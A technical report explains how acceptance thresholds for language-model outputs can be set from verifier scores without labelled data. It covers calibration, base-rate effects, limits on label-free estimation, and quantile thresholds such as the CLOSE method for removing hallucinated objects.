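# Setting acceptance thresholds from automatic verifiers without ground-truth labels

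## What is an acceptance threshold, and how is one normally set?

An acceptance threshold is the score above which an automatic system accepts an answer without further checking. The system scores each output, and someone has to choose the threshold. Systems built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, need one when they produce answers faster than people can read them. For example, a coding assistant may merge its own patches, or a moderation filter may remove posts, without human review.

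The problem of when to reject a doubtful case is older than language models. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on running AI agents inside companies, traces the optimal rule back to the computer scientist C. K. Chow. Researchers now call the general approach selective prediction, in which a system answers the cases it is likely to get right and gives no answer on the rest. The standard way to choose the cut-off requires a sample of answers that somebody has already marked right or wrong, but many systems have to set or move their thresholds without one.

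### The decision

A ground-truth label is a trusted record of whether an answer is correct. A method is label-free if it uses no such labels at the stage under discussion, though its designers may have used them during development. A verifier is any automatic procedure that gives an answer a score or a verdict, which is either pass or fail. Scores and verdicts are proxies, observable quantities that stand in for correctness.

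The simplest rule has two outcomes. As described in *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on small, fast decision models, the system uses the model's answer if the model's confidence in it is at least τ, and otherwise defers to someone or something else. The operator applies this rule from outside the model and can change τ at any time. By contrast, a model that replies "I don't know" learned that reply in training, and no threshold controls it.

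Real systems often add a step between accepting an answer and rejecting it. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system in which one language model judges whether another's answer is correct. If the judge's uncertainty is low enough, the system accepts its judgement. If not, the system searches the web, shows the judge what it found and asks again, with a second threshold. Cases that fail both thresholds go to a person. On a set of trivia questions, with a permitted error of 20%, one judge settled about 45% of cases without a search. Other systems reject a failing answer and generate a new one.

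### What there is to measure

Coverage is the share of all answers that the system accepts. Error among accepted, also called selective risk, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This is the error rate users experience, because they receive only the accepted answers.

Two further rates describe the verifier. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and the false-reject rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The false-accept rate and error among accepted are easy to confuse because both count the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The false-accept rate divides that count by all wrong answers, while error among accepted divides it by all accepted answers.

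Different papers use the term "false positive" for opposite errors. In *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, it means a wrong answer that the verifier rewards. In *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations, it means a genuine citation that the tool flags, which is a false reject in this report's terms.

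Neither error rate is very informative alone. For example, a verifier that rejects everything has a false-accept rate of zero. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested verifiers that 19 current models had written for agent tasks. The verifiers rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid solutions, but they accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. On one group of tasks, the verifiers written by GPT-5.6-sol accepted none of the benchmark's attacks, but they also accepted just 23% of the valid solutions. A stricter threshold accepts fewer wrong answers but rejects more correct ones.

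### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers at that confidence that are correct. If a well-calibrated model assigns 80% confidence to each of a thousand answers, about 800 of them are right. Researchers usually measure the mismatch by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

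Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A score can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and it can separate them without being well calibrated. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its good answers from its bad ones. In the opposite case, every correct answer scores 0.30 and every wrong one 0.29. These scores are badly calibrated, but a threshold between them removes every error.

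Temperature scaling, the most common repair for overconfident scores, changes their calibration but not their ranking. It divides the log-odds of each score by a constant T, which engineers fit on labelled data. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.80 becomes 0.67, so both scores fall but their order stays the same. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that after any strictly increasing rescaling, every set of answers that some threshold would have accepted before can still be accepted by some threshold. The available trade-offs between coverage and error therefore stay the same, as does the AUROC. A rescaling does change which answers clear a fixed threshold such as 0.9, so an operator who rescales the scores has to move the threshold too.

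*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) shows that better calibration does not guarantee better discrimination. Hu tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators and used labelled items to fit one temperature to each. Calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but no decisions changed. Before the fitting, OLMo-2-7B had a lower calibration error than Gemma-2-9B (0.127 against 0.168). Yet in the more confident half of each model's decisions, OLMo's error rate was 24.7% and Gemma's was 8.4%. High accuracy does not guarantee good discrimination either. In Shen's tests, Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of a set of school science questions correctly, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.509, barely better than chance.

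Temperature scaling can, however, reorder answers slightly when engineers apply it to the raw outputs for several options at once, before those outputs become probabilities, as *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) points out. This produces small gains.

### Why the same threshold can mean different things

Suppose a system produces 1,000 answers, 700 of them correct, and the verifier's current threshold passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The same system then gets a harder batch, in which only 300 of 1,000 answers are correct, while the verifier and the threshold stay the same.

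| | 700 correct | 300 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (90%) | 630 | 270 |
| Wrong answers accepted (30%) | 90 | 210 |
| All accepted answers | 720 | 480 |
| Error among accepted | 12.5% | 43.75% |

Nothing about the verifier has changed, and the error among accepted answers has more than tripled. With $p$ for the share of answers that are correct (the base rate), $a$ for the false-accept rate and $r$ for the false-reject rate, the general formula is

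$$\text{error among accepted} = \frac{(1-p)\,a}{(1-p)\,a + p\,(1-r)}.$$

This verifier passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so a pass triples the odds that an answer is correct. Odds of 7:3 become 7:1, while the harder batch's odds of 3:7 become only 9:7. To bring the error among the harder batch's accepted answers back down to 12.5% while still passing 90% of its correct answers, the verifier's false-accept rate would have to drop from 30% to about 5.5%.

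Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define a verifier's gain as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. Here the gain is 17.5 points in the first batch and 26.25 in the second, even though the second batch is harder. An engineer who tracked only the gain would think the second batch was going better.

The share of rejections that are correct also depends on how many of the items are bad. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.1 flagged 83.7% of invented citations and 41.1% of genuine ones. More than half of the benchmark's entries were invented, so about seven in ten flags were right. At the same flagging rates, 4% of the flags would be right if only 2% of the references were invented.

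A threshold such as "accept above 0.8" can therefore give a different error rate when the mix of questions or the model answering them changes. The verifier's own error rates can also change, although the example held them constant. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that one verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong mathematics answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

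### Kinds of verifier

Verifiers differ in how much a pass has to do with being correct. In rough order, from the closest tie to the loosest:

1. A proof checker, such as the one in the language Lean, accepts a proof only if each step follows by rule. A pass settles that the proof establishes the formal statement. It leaves open whether that statement captures the question somebody asked.
2. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. It is silent about every other input. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of short Python exercises in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of samples that a longer suite rejected, though on inspection only about half of those were really wrong.
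3. A check against outside evidence compares an answer with search results or a database. The evidence is independent of the model, but usually a model still reads it. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 access to bibliographic databases, it caught more invented citations (96.7%) and also flagged more genuine ones (47.8%), because it tended to treat one failed lookup as proof.
4. A second model reads the answer and gives an opinion. In one study in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, such a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of competition mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.
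5. The same model, asked again, judges its own work. Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, Lu and colleagues found that this brought the smallest gains, and that verifiers from a different model family brought the largest.
6. Agreement among samples involves no checking at all. The system asks the same model several times and trusts an answer that keeps coming back. The underlying quantity is self-consistency, the chance that a second, independent answer from the same model agrees with the first.

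In *Grading the Graders*, a conceptual paper, Yin (2026) defends an ordering of this sort by arguing that what matters is where the standard of correctness comes from. Yin argues that the second model is external to the system but not independent of it, since two language models tend to make similar mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) provides good evidence for this concern. It gave eight model judges 11,015 wrong mathematics answers, and at least six of the eight accepted a third of them.

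The ordering is only a rule of thumb, and it does not predict which way a given verifier will err. Gupta and Joshi conclude that this depends on what the verifier tests and who built it. Their survey includes a scoring model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, and sets of model-written software tests, 61.9% of which were defective and rejected the known correct solution. A loose verifier can also help much less on one task than on another. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model re-checked its own answers to science questions, and the error among the accepted 80% was 27.1%, compared with 36.9% when answers were scored by the average probability of their words. On questions built around popular misconceptions, the same re-check lowered the error from 44.4% to 39.5%, while a simpler score, the summed log-probability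 of the answer, lowered it to 37.5%.

### Setting the threshold when labels exist

Developers with a marked sample first choose a target, such as at most 15% of accepted answers being wrong. They sort the marked answers from highest to lowest score, then compute the error among the answers at or above each observed score. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that they need not try cut-offs between observed scores, because the error changes only when the cut-off crosses one. They keep the lowest cut-off whose error is within the target, which Shen shows gives the largest coverage the target allows on that sample. If no cut-off qualifies, the system should accept nothing.

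The sweep has to run to the end of the list because the error can rise above the target and then fall back below it. For example, suppose the target is 15% and ten marked answers are all correct except the fifth and the tenth. The error is zero through the fourth answer, jumps to 20% at the fifth, falls below 15% at the seventh and reaches 11% at the ninth, before the tenth takes it back to 20%. The right cut-off is the ninth score, but a search that stopped at the first violation would accept only four answers. Ten answers are far too few to trust, and careful versions of the method compare the target with an upper confidence bound on the error instead of the observed error.

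### Why the labels are often missing

Marking answers costs money, and in specialised subjects it takes an expert. Badshah and colleagues add that when an agent answers open-ended questions in real use, there are no pre-collected answers to mark against. Some answers are hard to mark even with time and expertise. For example, whether a real paper cited with the wrong venue counts as an invented citation depends on the definition. Kim and colleagues found that the choice of definition changes which verifier performs best, and conferences have not agreed on a definition.

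A threshold set with labels from one domain does not carry over well to another. Shen set thresholds on the science questions for a target error rate of 20%, then applied them to the questions about misconceptions. All five models exceeded the target, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama3.1-8B answered 75.8% of the science questions correctly but only 50.7% of the misconception questions. Its old threshold accepted nearly 96% of its answers to the misconception questions, and about half of those were wrong.

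Inputs also drift within a single domain. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found that a moderate change in the mix of question groups pushed errors above the per-group budget in 47% of trials. Changing the model that generates the answers has a similar effect. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested 19 scoring models and found that wrong answers from a stronger generator passed a fixed threshold more often than those from a weaker one. The difference vanished when the researchers reset the threshold so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, but doing so requires knowing which answers are correct. Each new model or stream of questions therefore requires new labels, and a system in daily use may encounter both within a month.

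Without ground-truth labels, a system can still count its coverage exactly. The other three rates depend on which answers are wrong, and that cannot be determined from scores and verdicts alone.

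## What can verdicts and scores reveal about correctness when no answer has been marked?

Suppose one language model answers 1,000 questions about tax law and another verifies the answers. Both learned the law from documents written before this year. The verifier passes 700 answers. If the law hasn't changed, 630 of the 700 are correct, and the error rate among accepted answers is 10%. If parliament amended the law in January, 140 of those 630 are out of date, which leaves 490 correct and raises the error rate to 30%.

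Neither model has access to the amendment, so the scores, verdicts and rates of agreement between repeated samples are identical in these two worlds. Any procedure that uses only those records must therefore choose the same threshold in both. If the operator wants at most 15% of accepted answers to be wrong, accepting the 700 answers misses that target in the world with the amendment, while rejecting them all discards 630 correct answers in the world without it. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the records don't show how many of the remaining answers the amendment affected. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because the odds of each choice are the same in both worlds.

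A web search might distinguish these two worlds by finding the amendment, but the amendment is outside evidence. A search would also fail on other pairs, such as one in which many websites repeat the same mistake.

Even the overall accuracy would not show how well the verifier separates correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose the operator learned that 700 of the 1,000 answers were correct, the same number the verifier accepted. If 630 of the accepted answers are correct, the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 23% of wrong ones. If only 490 are correct, it accepts 70% of both, so its verdicts give no information about which answers are correct.

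### The general result

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write the pass rate as a single equation. With $p$, $a$ and $r$ again standing for the share of correct answers, the false-accept rate and the false-reject rate,

$$\text{pass rate} = p\,(1-r) + (1-p)\,a.$$

The system can measure the left side, but the right side has three unknowns. If the verifier passes wrong answers at the same rate as correct ones ($a = 1-r$), $p$ drops out of the equation and could be anything from 0 to 1.

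More verifiers and more samples produce longer records, but they don't remove the difficulty. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove this for any panel of language models, each asked any number of times. They study models that label items as, say, toxic or harmless, and the argument carries over to correct and wrong answers. Let $u$ stand for everything the system has recorded about an answer, and let $f(u)$ be the share of answers with that record. If $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the corresponding shares among correct and wrong answers, then

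$$f(u) = p\,f_1(u) + (1-p)\,f_0(u).$$

Setting $f_1$ and $f_0$ both equal to $f$ satisfies this equation for every $p$, so the records are compatible with any share of correct answers.

Assuming that correct answers get at least as many passes as wrong ones on average doesn't help, because the two could still be equal. Chen and colleagues also show that a 95% confidence interval for $p$ that is valid in all these worlds must cover the entire range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

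If a question has a single right answer and two samples give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. So if the two samples disagree on 40% of such questions, at least 20% of all the answers are wrong. Agreement puts no upper limit on the error rate, because two samples can share a mistake.

### Old labels and new data

*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016) explains that estimating a model's error from unlabelled inputs requires assumptions, because without them the relation between inputs and true labels could be anything.

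In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider an easier case, in which the developer also has labelled data from an earlier period. They prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, the old labelled data and the new inputs determine accuracy on the new data only with an added assumption about what changed. The assumption must be strong enough to determine how likely each label is for each new input, which is also what the developer would need to know to build the best possible classifier.

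For example, suppose a spam filter flags every message that contains a link. In an old batch of 1,000 labelled messages, 450 of the 500 spam messages and 150 of the 500 genuine ones contain links, so the filter is wrong on 200 messages, or 20%. In a new, unlabelled batch, 840 of 1,000 messages contain links. The filter's new error rate depends on why links have become more common:

- **Covariate shift.** The mix of messages has changed, but a message with a link is spam as often as before (75% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a message without one). The filter is then wrong on 210 messages with links and 20 without, an error rate of 23%.
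- **Label shift.** The share of spam has changed, but spam and genuine messages each contain links as often as before. In that case the new batch must hold 900 spam messages and 100 genuine ones. The filter misses 90 of the former and flags 30 of the latter, an error rate of 12%.

Both explanations fit the old labels and the new messages perfectly. Garg and colleagues construct a similar example and conclude that a method giving the right estimate under covariate shift will give a wrong one under label shift, and vice versa.

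### The claim of zero information

The same reasoning applies to calibration. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) considers procedures that estimate a model's calibration error without ground-truth labels, such as asking the model again, measuring agreement between samples or using another model as a judge. The worst-case error of any such estimate is at least min(L, 1)/2 (Theorem 7), where L limits how quickly the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. When L is 1 or more, the worst-case error is therefore at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, however much computing the procedure uses.

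The proof compares two cases in which the model's outputs are identical. In the first, the model is perfectly calibrated. In the second, its accuracy exceeds its confidence by min(L, 1) at every confidence level. A label-free procedure returns the same estimate in both cases, but the true calibration errors differ by min(L, 1), so the estimate must be off by at least half that amount in at least one case.

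The constant needs correcting. When L is at least 1, the second world has a gap of 1, which is possible only if the model states 0% confidence and is always right. Wang's appendix places this gap at confidence levels near the model's actual accuracy. At 90% confidence, the model would then have to be correct 190% of the time.

The argument still works if every answer in the second world is wrong instead. The calibration error there equals the model's average confidence, and the gap changes one-for-one with confidence, which the theorem allows when L is at least 1. If average confidence is 0.9, a label-free estimate must then be off by at least 0.45 in one of the two worlds. When average confidence is low, a world in which every answer is right gives the stronger bound. The stronger bound is at least 0.25 for any average confidence.

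The same problem arises in less extreme cases. If a model reports 90% confidence on every answer, it may be right 90% of the time or only 80%. The calibration error is 0 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, but a label-free estimate is the same in both, so it must be off by at least 0.05 in one of them.

Wang summarises the theorem as showing that self-evaluation without labels provides "exactly zero information about calibration", and extends the claim to models' self-reported hallucination rates. This is too strong as a description of real models, whose confidence may still be related to correctness. The theorem is a worst-case result, showing only that no label-free estimator of calibration error is accurate in every possible world.

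In Wang's own data, confidence and accuracy are related. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, their rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.95 for three models. Confidence was less strongly correlated with the size of the calibration gap (0.39 to 0.53), and two of those three correlations were not statistically significant. Similar null results on other benchmarks, which Wang treats as support for the theorem, are weak evidence because the correlations compare groups of answers sorted by confidence, and there were often very few groups. For example, one correlation of −0.50 has a p-value of 0.67, which is what three groups would give.

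Agreement between samples can also help indicate whether an answer is correct. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested this on 36 combinations of reasoning models and question sets in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. Agreement across 100 samples distinguished correct answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.836. The theorem doesn't rule out this result, but the researchers needed ground-truth labels to measure it.

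An operator who has seen many results like this can reasonably expect agreement to track correctness on a similar task, but new unlabelled data cannot test that expectation. For example, if someone starts out thinking that a tax law is nine times as likely to be unamended as amended, they should still think so after studying all 1,000 scores and verdicts, because both possibilities predict exactly the same records.

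### The fitting gap and the proxy gap

An inequality that Zollo and colleagues use to analyse their agreement-based calibration method separates what unlabelled data can fix from what they cannot. Let $C$ be the confidence that the system reports for an answer, $S$ the proxy (here, self-consistency) and $Z$ correctness, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then, among answers with the same reported confidence,

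$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C\,\big| \;\le\; \underbrace{\big|\,\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\,\big|}_{\text{fitting gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big|\,\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]\,\big|}_{\text{proxy gap}}.$$

The left side is the distance between confidence and actual accuracy. The fitting gap is the distance between confidence and the proxy, and the proxy gap is the distance between the proxy and accuracy. The inequality holds for any proxy because it only splits one difference into two.

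A system can observe both its confidence and its proxy, so with enough unlabelled questions it can make the fitting gap very small. The proxy gap also depends on $Z$, which the system never observes. Suppose the tax system's 700 accepted answers have an average self-consistency of 90%, and the system reports 90% confidence in each. The fitting gap is then zero whether or not parliament amended the law, but the proxy gap is zero without the amendment and 20 percentage points with it.

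Reducing the fitting gap can make calibration worse, because the two gaps sometimes cancel. If confidence is 70%, agreement 80% and accuracy 70%, confidence already matches accuracy. Recalibrating it to match agreement would raise it to 80% and introduce an error of 10 percentage points.

### Assumptions that limit the proxy gap

Label-free methods therefore need either a way to estimate the proxy gap or a reason from outside the unlabelled scores and verdicts to believe that it is small.

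A **sound checker** never passes a wrong answer, so the error rate among accepted answers is zero for any mix of questions. An argument about how the checker works can establish this without labels. For a proof checker, that argument is very strong, but it covers only the formal statement.

Partial knowledge about a verifier also helps. Suppose a verifier passes 700 of 1,000 answers, and the operator has good reason to believe that its false-accept rate is at most 30%. The 300 rejected answers must include at least 70% of all the wrong ones, so there are at most about 429 wrong answers. At most 30% of those, or about 129, can have passed, so the error rate among accepted answers is at most about 18%. This rules out the amended tax law scenario, where the false-accept rate is at least 41%.

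Chen and colleagues derive bounds of this kind and apply them to three language models that labelled responses as toxic. They used 1,000 expert-labelled items to set limits on each model's error rates. Even with these limits, the bounds on the share of toxic responses were wide, from 46.8% to 74.4%. The true share was 65.0%.

A system can estimate accuracy from verdicts alone if its verifiers make **independent errors**. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, prove that three verifiers are enough if each does better than chance and their errors are independent given the task type and whether the answer is correct. The pattern of verdicts then determines the share of correct answers and each verifier's error rates. Two verifiers are generally not enough, because they provide three measurements for five unknowns.

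Language models are unlikely to meet this condition. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that they share training data and often belong to the same model families. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges in a panel were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of the three-verifier estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the verifiers' mistakes became more strongly linked. An error of 3.4 points may be tolerable, but an operator without labels can't tell from the verdicts how strongly the mistakes are linked, and so can't tell whether the error is that small.

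**A stable link between score and correctness** lets developers apply what they learned from earlier labelled data to new, unlabelled data. Garg and colleagues propose a simple way to do this. If a model got 80% of the labelled examples right, they find the confidence level that 80% of those examples exceed. If only 65% of new examples exceed it, they estimate that the model is now right 65% of the time. On image and language benchmarks, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The researchers acknowledge that the method must fail on some kinds of change in the data, which follows from an impossibility result in the same paper.

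Developers can also carry over a verifier's error rates. Solving the pass-rate equation for $p$ gives a standard correction, which Lee and colleagues recommend:

$$p = \frac{\text{pass rate} - a}{1 - r - a}.$$

The correction solves for the share of correct answers, so it still works if that share changes, but it fails if the verifier's error rates change. Suppose labelled data gave a false-reject rate of 10% and a false-accept rate of 30%, but on a new batch of longer tasks the verifier rejects 40% of correct answers and still accepts 30% of incorrect ones. If two-thirds of the new answers are correct, the verifier passes half of the batch, and the formula puts the share of correct answers at one-third.

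Changes this large do occur. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of language models judging agents carrying out tasks on websites. One judge recognised 84% of successes in the shortest third of runs but only 18% in the longest third. Applying a single pair of error rates to agents that had not been used to measure them gave estimates up to 19 points too low or 10 points too high.

A developer can reduce this problem by measuring the error rates separately for each type of task. Ameur and colleagues prove that this gives the right answer if the labelled data include both successes and failures for every type of task in the new batch, the verifier is informative on each type, and its error rates within each type stay the same. Meeting the first condition takes many labels. In a simulation with 48 types of task, the types with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures made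 up 21% of the new tasks when there were 600 labels, and 80% when there were 4,800.

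## Can a threshold be set from the spread of the scores alone?

An operator can choose a share of outputs to refuse instead of choosing a threshold score. The system then refuses the lowest-scoring fraction q of its recent outputs, whatever scale the scores are on. If q is 20% and there are 1,000 recent outputs, it refuses the 200 with the lowest scores. The threshold is therefore a quantile of recent scores, and it moves as new scores arrive.

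A quantile threshold accepts or refuses by rank, so unlike a fixed threshold it needs no adjustment when scores are rescaled. This is useful because different models' scores fall in very different parts of the scale. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) had two models rate the objects mentioned in their own image descriptions. Refusing the most doubtful 35% of mentions required a threshold of 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Multiplying log-odds by about 8.4 turns 0.75 into 0.9999 without changing any rank, so this gap need not mean that the models rank their mentions differently.

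### How CLOSE sets its threshold

CLOSE works with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, and removes invented objects from their descriptions as they write. When a description first names an object, such as a toaster, CLOSE shows the same model the image without the description, asks whether there is a toaster in the image, and records the probability of "yes". Across two benchmarks, the two models tested answered "no" for 44% to 62% of the objects they had wrongly named. Used as a score, the probability of "yes" had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95.

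For the other invented objects, the model answers "yes" with probabilities that overlap those of real objects. CLOSE therefore adds a second score from a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations at the object's name. Training a probe normally requires ground-truth labels. CLOSE uses pseudo-labels instead, which are labels that a system assigns itself and then treats as true. They come from four signs that an object may be invented:

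- The activations barely change when a plain grey image replaces the photograph.
- The activations are unlike those for objects named in other images.
- The model's internal state has moved away from the image's content since the description began.
- A late layer of the model spreads its probability over many possible words.

The system ranks all its stored mentions by each sign and adds up the ranks for each mention. It labels the most suspicious 12.5% as invented and the least suspicious 50% as real, and leaves out the rest. It trains the probe on these labels. Then it ranks the mentions again, with 80% of the weight on the probe and 20% on the original signs, and retrains the probe. It does this ten times.

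To combine the two scores, let $y(m)$ be the probability of "yes" for a mention $m$, and let $s(m)$ be the probe's score, which is higher for more suspicious mentions. $R$ converts a value into its rank among stored values of the same kind, from 0 to 1. Then

$$\text{risk}(m) = 0.7\,R\big(1-y(m)\big) + 0.3\,R\big(s(m)\big),$$

and the system refuses $m$ if

$$\text{risk}(m) > \tau_q, \qquad \tau_q = Q_{1-q}\big(\{\text{risk}(m') : m' \in M\}\big),$$

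where $M$ is the memory of past mentions and $Q_{1-q}$ is the value that a share $1-q$ of them do not exceed. For example, a mention that ranks at 0.9 on the first score and 0.6 on the second has a risk of 0.81. If q is 20% and four-fifths of the stored risks are at or below 0.75, the system refuses it. It then deletes the word, bans it and lets the model continue from that point.

The memory starts with mentions from 100 to 200 unlabelled images. CLOSE updates the threshold every 10 images and retrains the probe every 100, using only earlier images. It stores rejected mentions as well as accepted ones, because storing only accepted mentions would make the threshold drift.

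### What the quantile guarantees

The guarantee covers the refusal rate. Suppose the $n$ stored risks and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new risk is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, which gives

$$q - \frac{1}{n+1} \;\le\; \Pr(\text{refuse}) \;\le\; q + \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

If the mentions are exchangeable, 499 stored mentions keep the probability of refusal within 0.2 percentage points of the target. In practice exchangeability holds only roughly, because objects in one image tend to occur together and each refusal leads the model to write something new. In 18 test runs, the actual refusal rate stayed within 3.3 percentage points of the target.

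Tied scores can break the guarantee. When Wang and Lai stored Qwen3-VL-8B's probabilities in single precision, 55% of mentions on one benchmark rounded to exactly 1. The threshold could not separate them, so the refusal rate was 90.7% instead of the target 50%. Double precision brought it down to 49.5%.

Wang and Lai acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover the error rate. Even a perfect ranking would not change this. Suppose q is 20% and every wrong output scores below every correct one. In a stream of 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, the system refuses all 50 errors but also needlessly refuses 150 correct outputs, or 15% of the stream. In a stream of 1,000 with 400 errors, it refuses 200 errors and accepts the other 200, so a quarter of the 800 accepted outputs are wrong.

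In general, if $w$ is the share of outputs that are wrong, a perfect ranking gives

$$\text{correct outputs refused} = \max(0,\,q-w), \qquad \text{error among accepted} = \frac{\max(0,\,w-q)}{1-q},$$

with the first quantity measured as a share of all outputs. Both are zero only when q equals the error rate. An imperfect ranking can only make them worse.

A fixed threshold might have handled both streams. If correct outputs always scored above 0.8 and wrong ones below 0.6, a threshold of 0.7 would refuse exactly 5% of the first stream and 40% of the second. A fixed threshold is therefore the better choice when the link between score and correctness is more stable than the error rate. A quantile threshold works only if the error rate is stable and the operator already knows it.

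A quantile threshold also removes a warning. If outputs get worse and their scores fall, a fixed threshold refuses more of them, and the operator can see the refusal rate rise. A quantile threshold moves down with the scores and brings the refusal rate back to q, so the operator has to watch the threshold to notice the change.

### Fewer invented objects, at a cost

Wang and Lai tested CLOSE on 500 photographs from COCO, a collection of images with labelled objects. The counts of invented objects below exclude known errors made by the standard scoring script, such as counting the colour orange as a fruit.

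| Model | Share refused (q) | Invented objects | Real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 422 | 1,232 |
| | 20% | 177 | 1,198 |
| | 50% | 13 | 826 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | none | 313 | 1,212 |
| | 20% | 67 | 1,173 |
| | 35% | 14 | 1,027 |

At 20%, CLOSE removed more than half of LLaVA's invented objects and almost four-fifths of Qwen's, while the number of real objects fell by about 3%. The stricter settings removed nearly all the invented objects but also cut the number of real ones by 33% and 15%.

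Removing the last few errors may have meant losing many more real objects. Wang and Lai had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, check Qwen's counted errors against the images twice. Both checks found the object absent in only 58 of the 313 cases. In many of the others, the object was there but missing from the annotations, or the word meant something else, as when the script counted a "vessel sink" as a boat. CLOSE left 8 errors confirmed by both checks at 20% and none at 35%, but the number of real objects lost from the original descriptions rose from 47 to 189. By a looser count, which requires only one check to find the object absent, the errors fell from 15 to 2.

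The same q also removes a larger share of real objects from a model that makes fewer errors. In the original descriptions, invented objects made up about 13% of the objects named by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 21% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 22% for Qwen3.5-9B. With q at 35%, the three models lost 23%, 16% and 14% of their real objects. A perfect ranking of the original objects would have lost 25%, 18% and 16%, so most of the loss came from the size of q, and a better score could not have prevented it. The actual losses were slightly smaller, probably because the models named more invented objects after a refusal, which used up part of the quota.

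Errors are also more common later in a description. Across the models and benchmarks tested, invented objects rose from 3–8% of mentions in the first third to 21–41% in the last third. When Wang and Lai applied a single yes-probability threshold that refused 35% of mentions overall, it refused 5–18% of real objects in the first fifth of the descriptions and 30–50% in the last fifth.

The refusal rate covers only the objects that the system checks. In a separate test on 500 images, Qwen3-VL-8B replaced some refused objects with words that CLOSE was not checking because they were outside the benchmark's vocabulary. Invented objects inside the vocabulary fell from 159 to 0, but those outside it rose from 153 to 210. Extending the checks to about 21,000 nouns cut the total number of invented objects from 312 to 9, but the descriptions then had 24% fewer real objects than the originals.

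### Where labels came in

CLOSE needs no ground-truth labels once it is running, but Wang and Lai used them to build it. They chose which layers of each model to read by testing them on 1,160 annotated images. They used development data to set the 0.7 weight and the shares of mentions that receive pseudo-labels, and they recommend using a small labelled set to choose the layers for each new model.

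These choices seem to have had little effect on the ranking. Reading the probe from any layer between 40% and 60% of the way through the network lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004, and changing the pseudo-label shares moved it by at most 0.011. Someone using a similar model could probably reuse the published settings, though finding this out required labels.

The choice of q matters much more. Wang and Lai describe it as how much deletion the operator will accept, and they set it separately for each model because models differ in how often they hallucinate objects. An operator who wants a particular error rate has to estimate how many outputs are wrong, which can't be done from the scores alone.

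### Earlier thresholds that followed a model's confidence

Researchers in semi-supervised learning developed moving thresholds some years before CLOSE. They train a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and use the threshold to decide which of the model's own predictions are reliable enough to learn from. CLOSE instead uses its threshold to decide what reaches the user.

FixMatch, a 2020 method described in *FlexMatch* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), uses a fixed confidence threshold of 0.95. The model first classifies a slightly altered copy of an unlabelled image. If its confidence exceeds the threshold, the predicted class becomes a pseudo-label, and the model trains to predict that class for a heavily altered copy. Few predictions pass early in training, and the fewest come from classes that are hard to learn.

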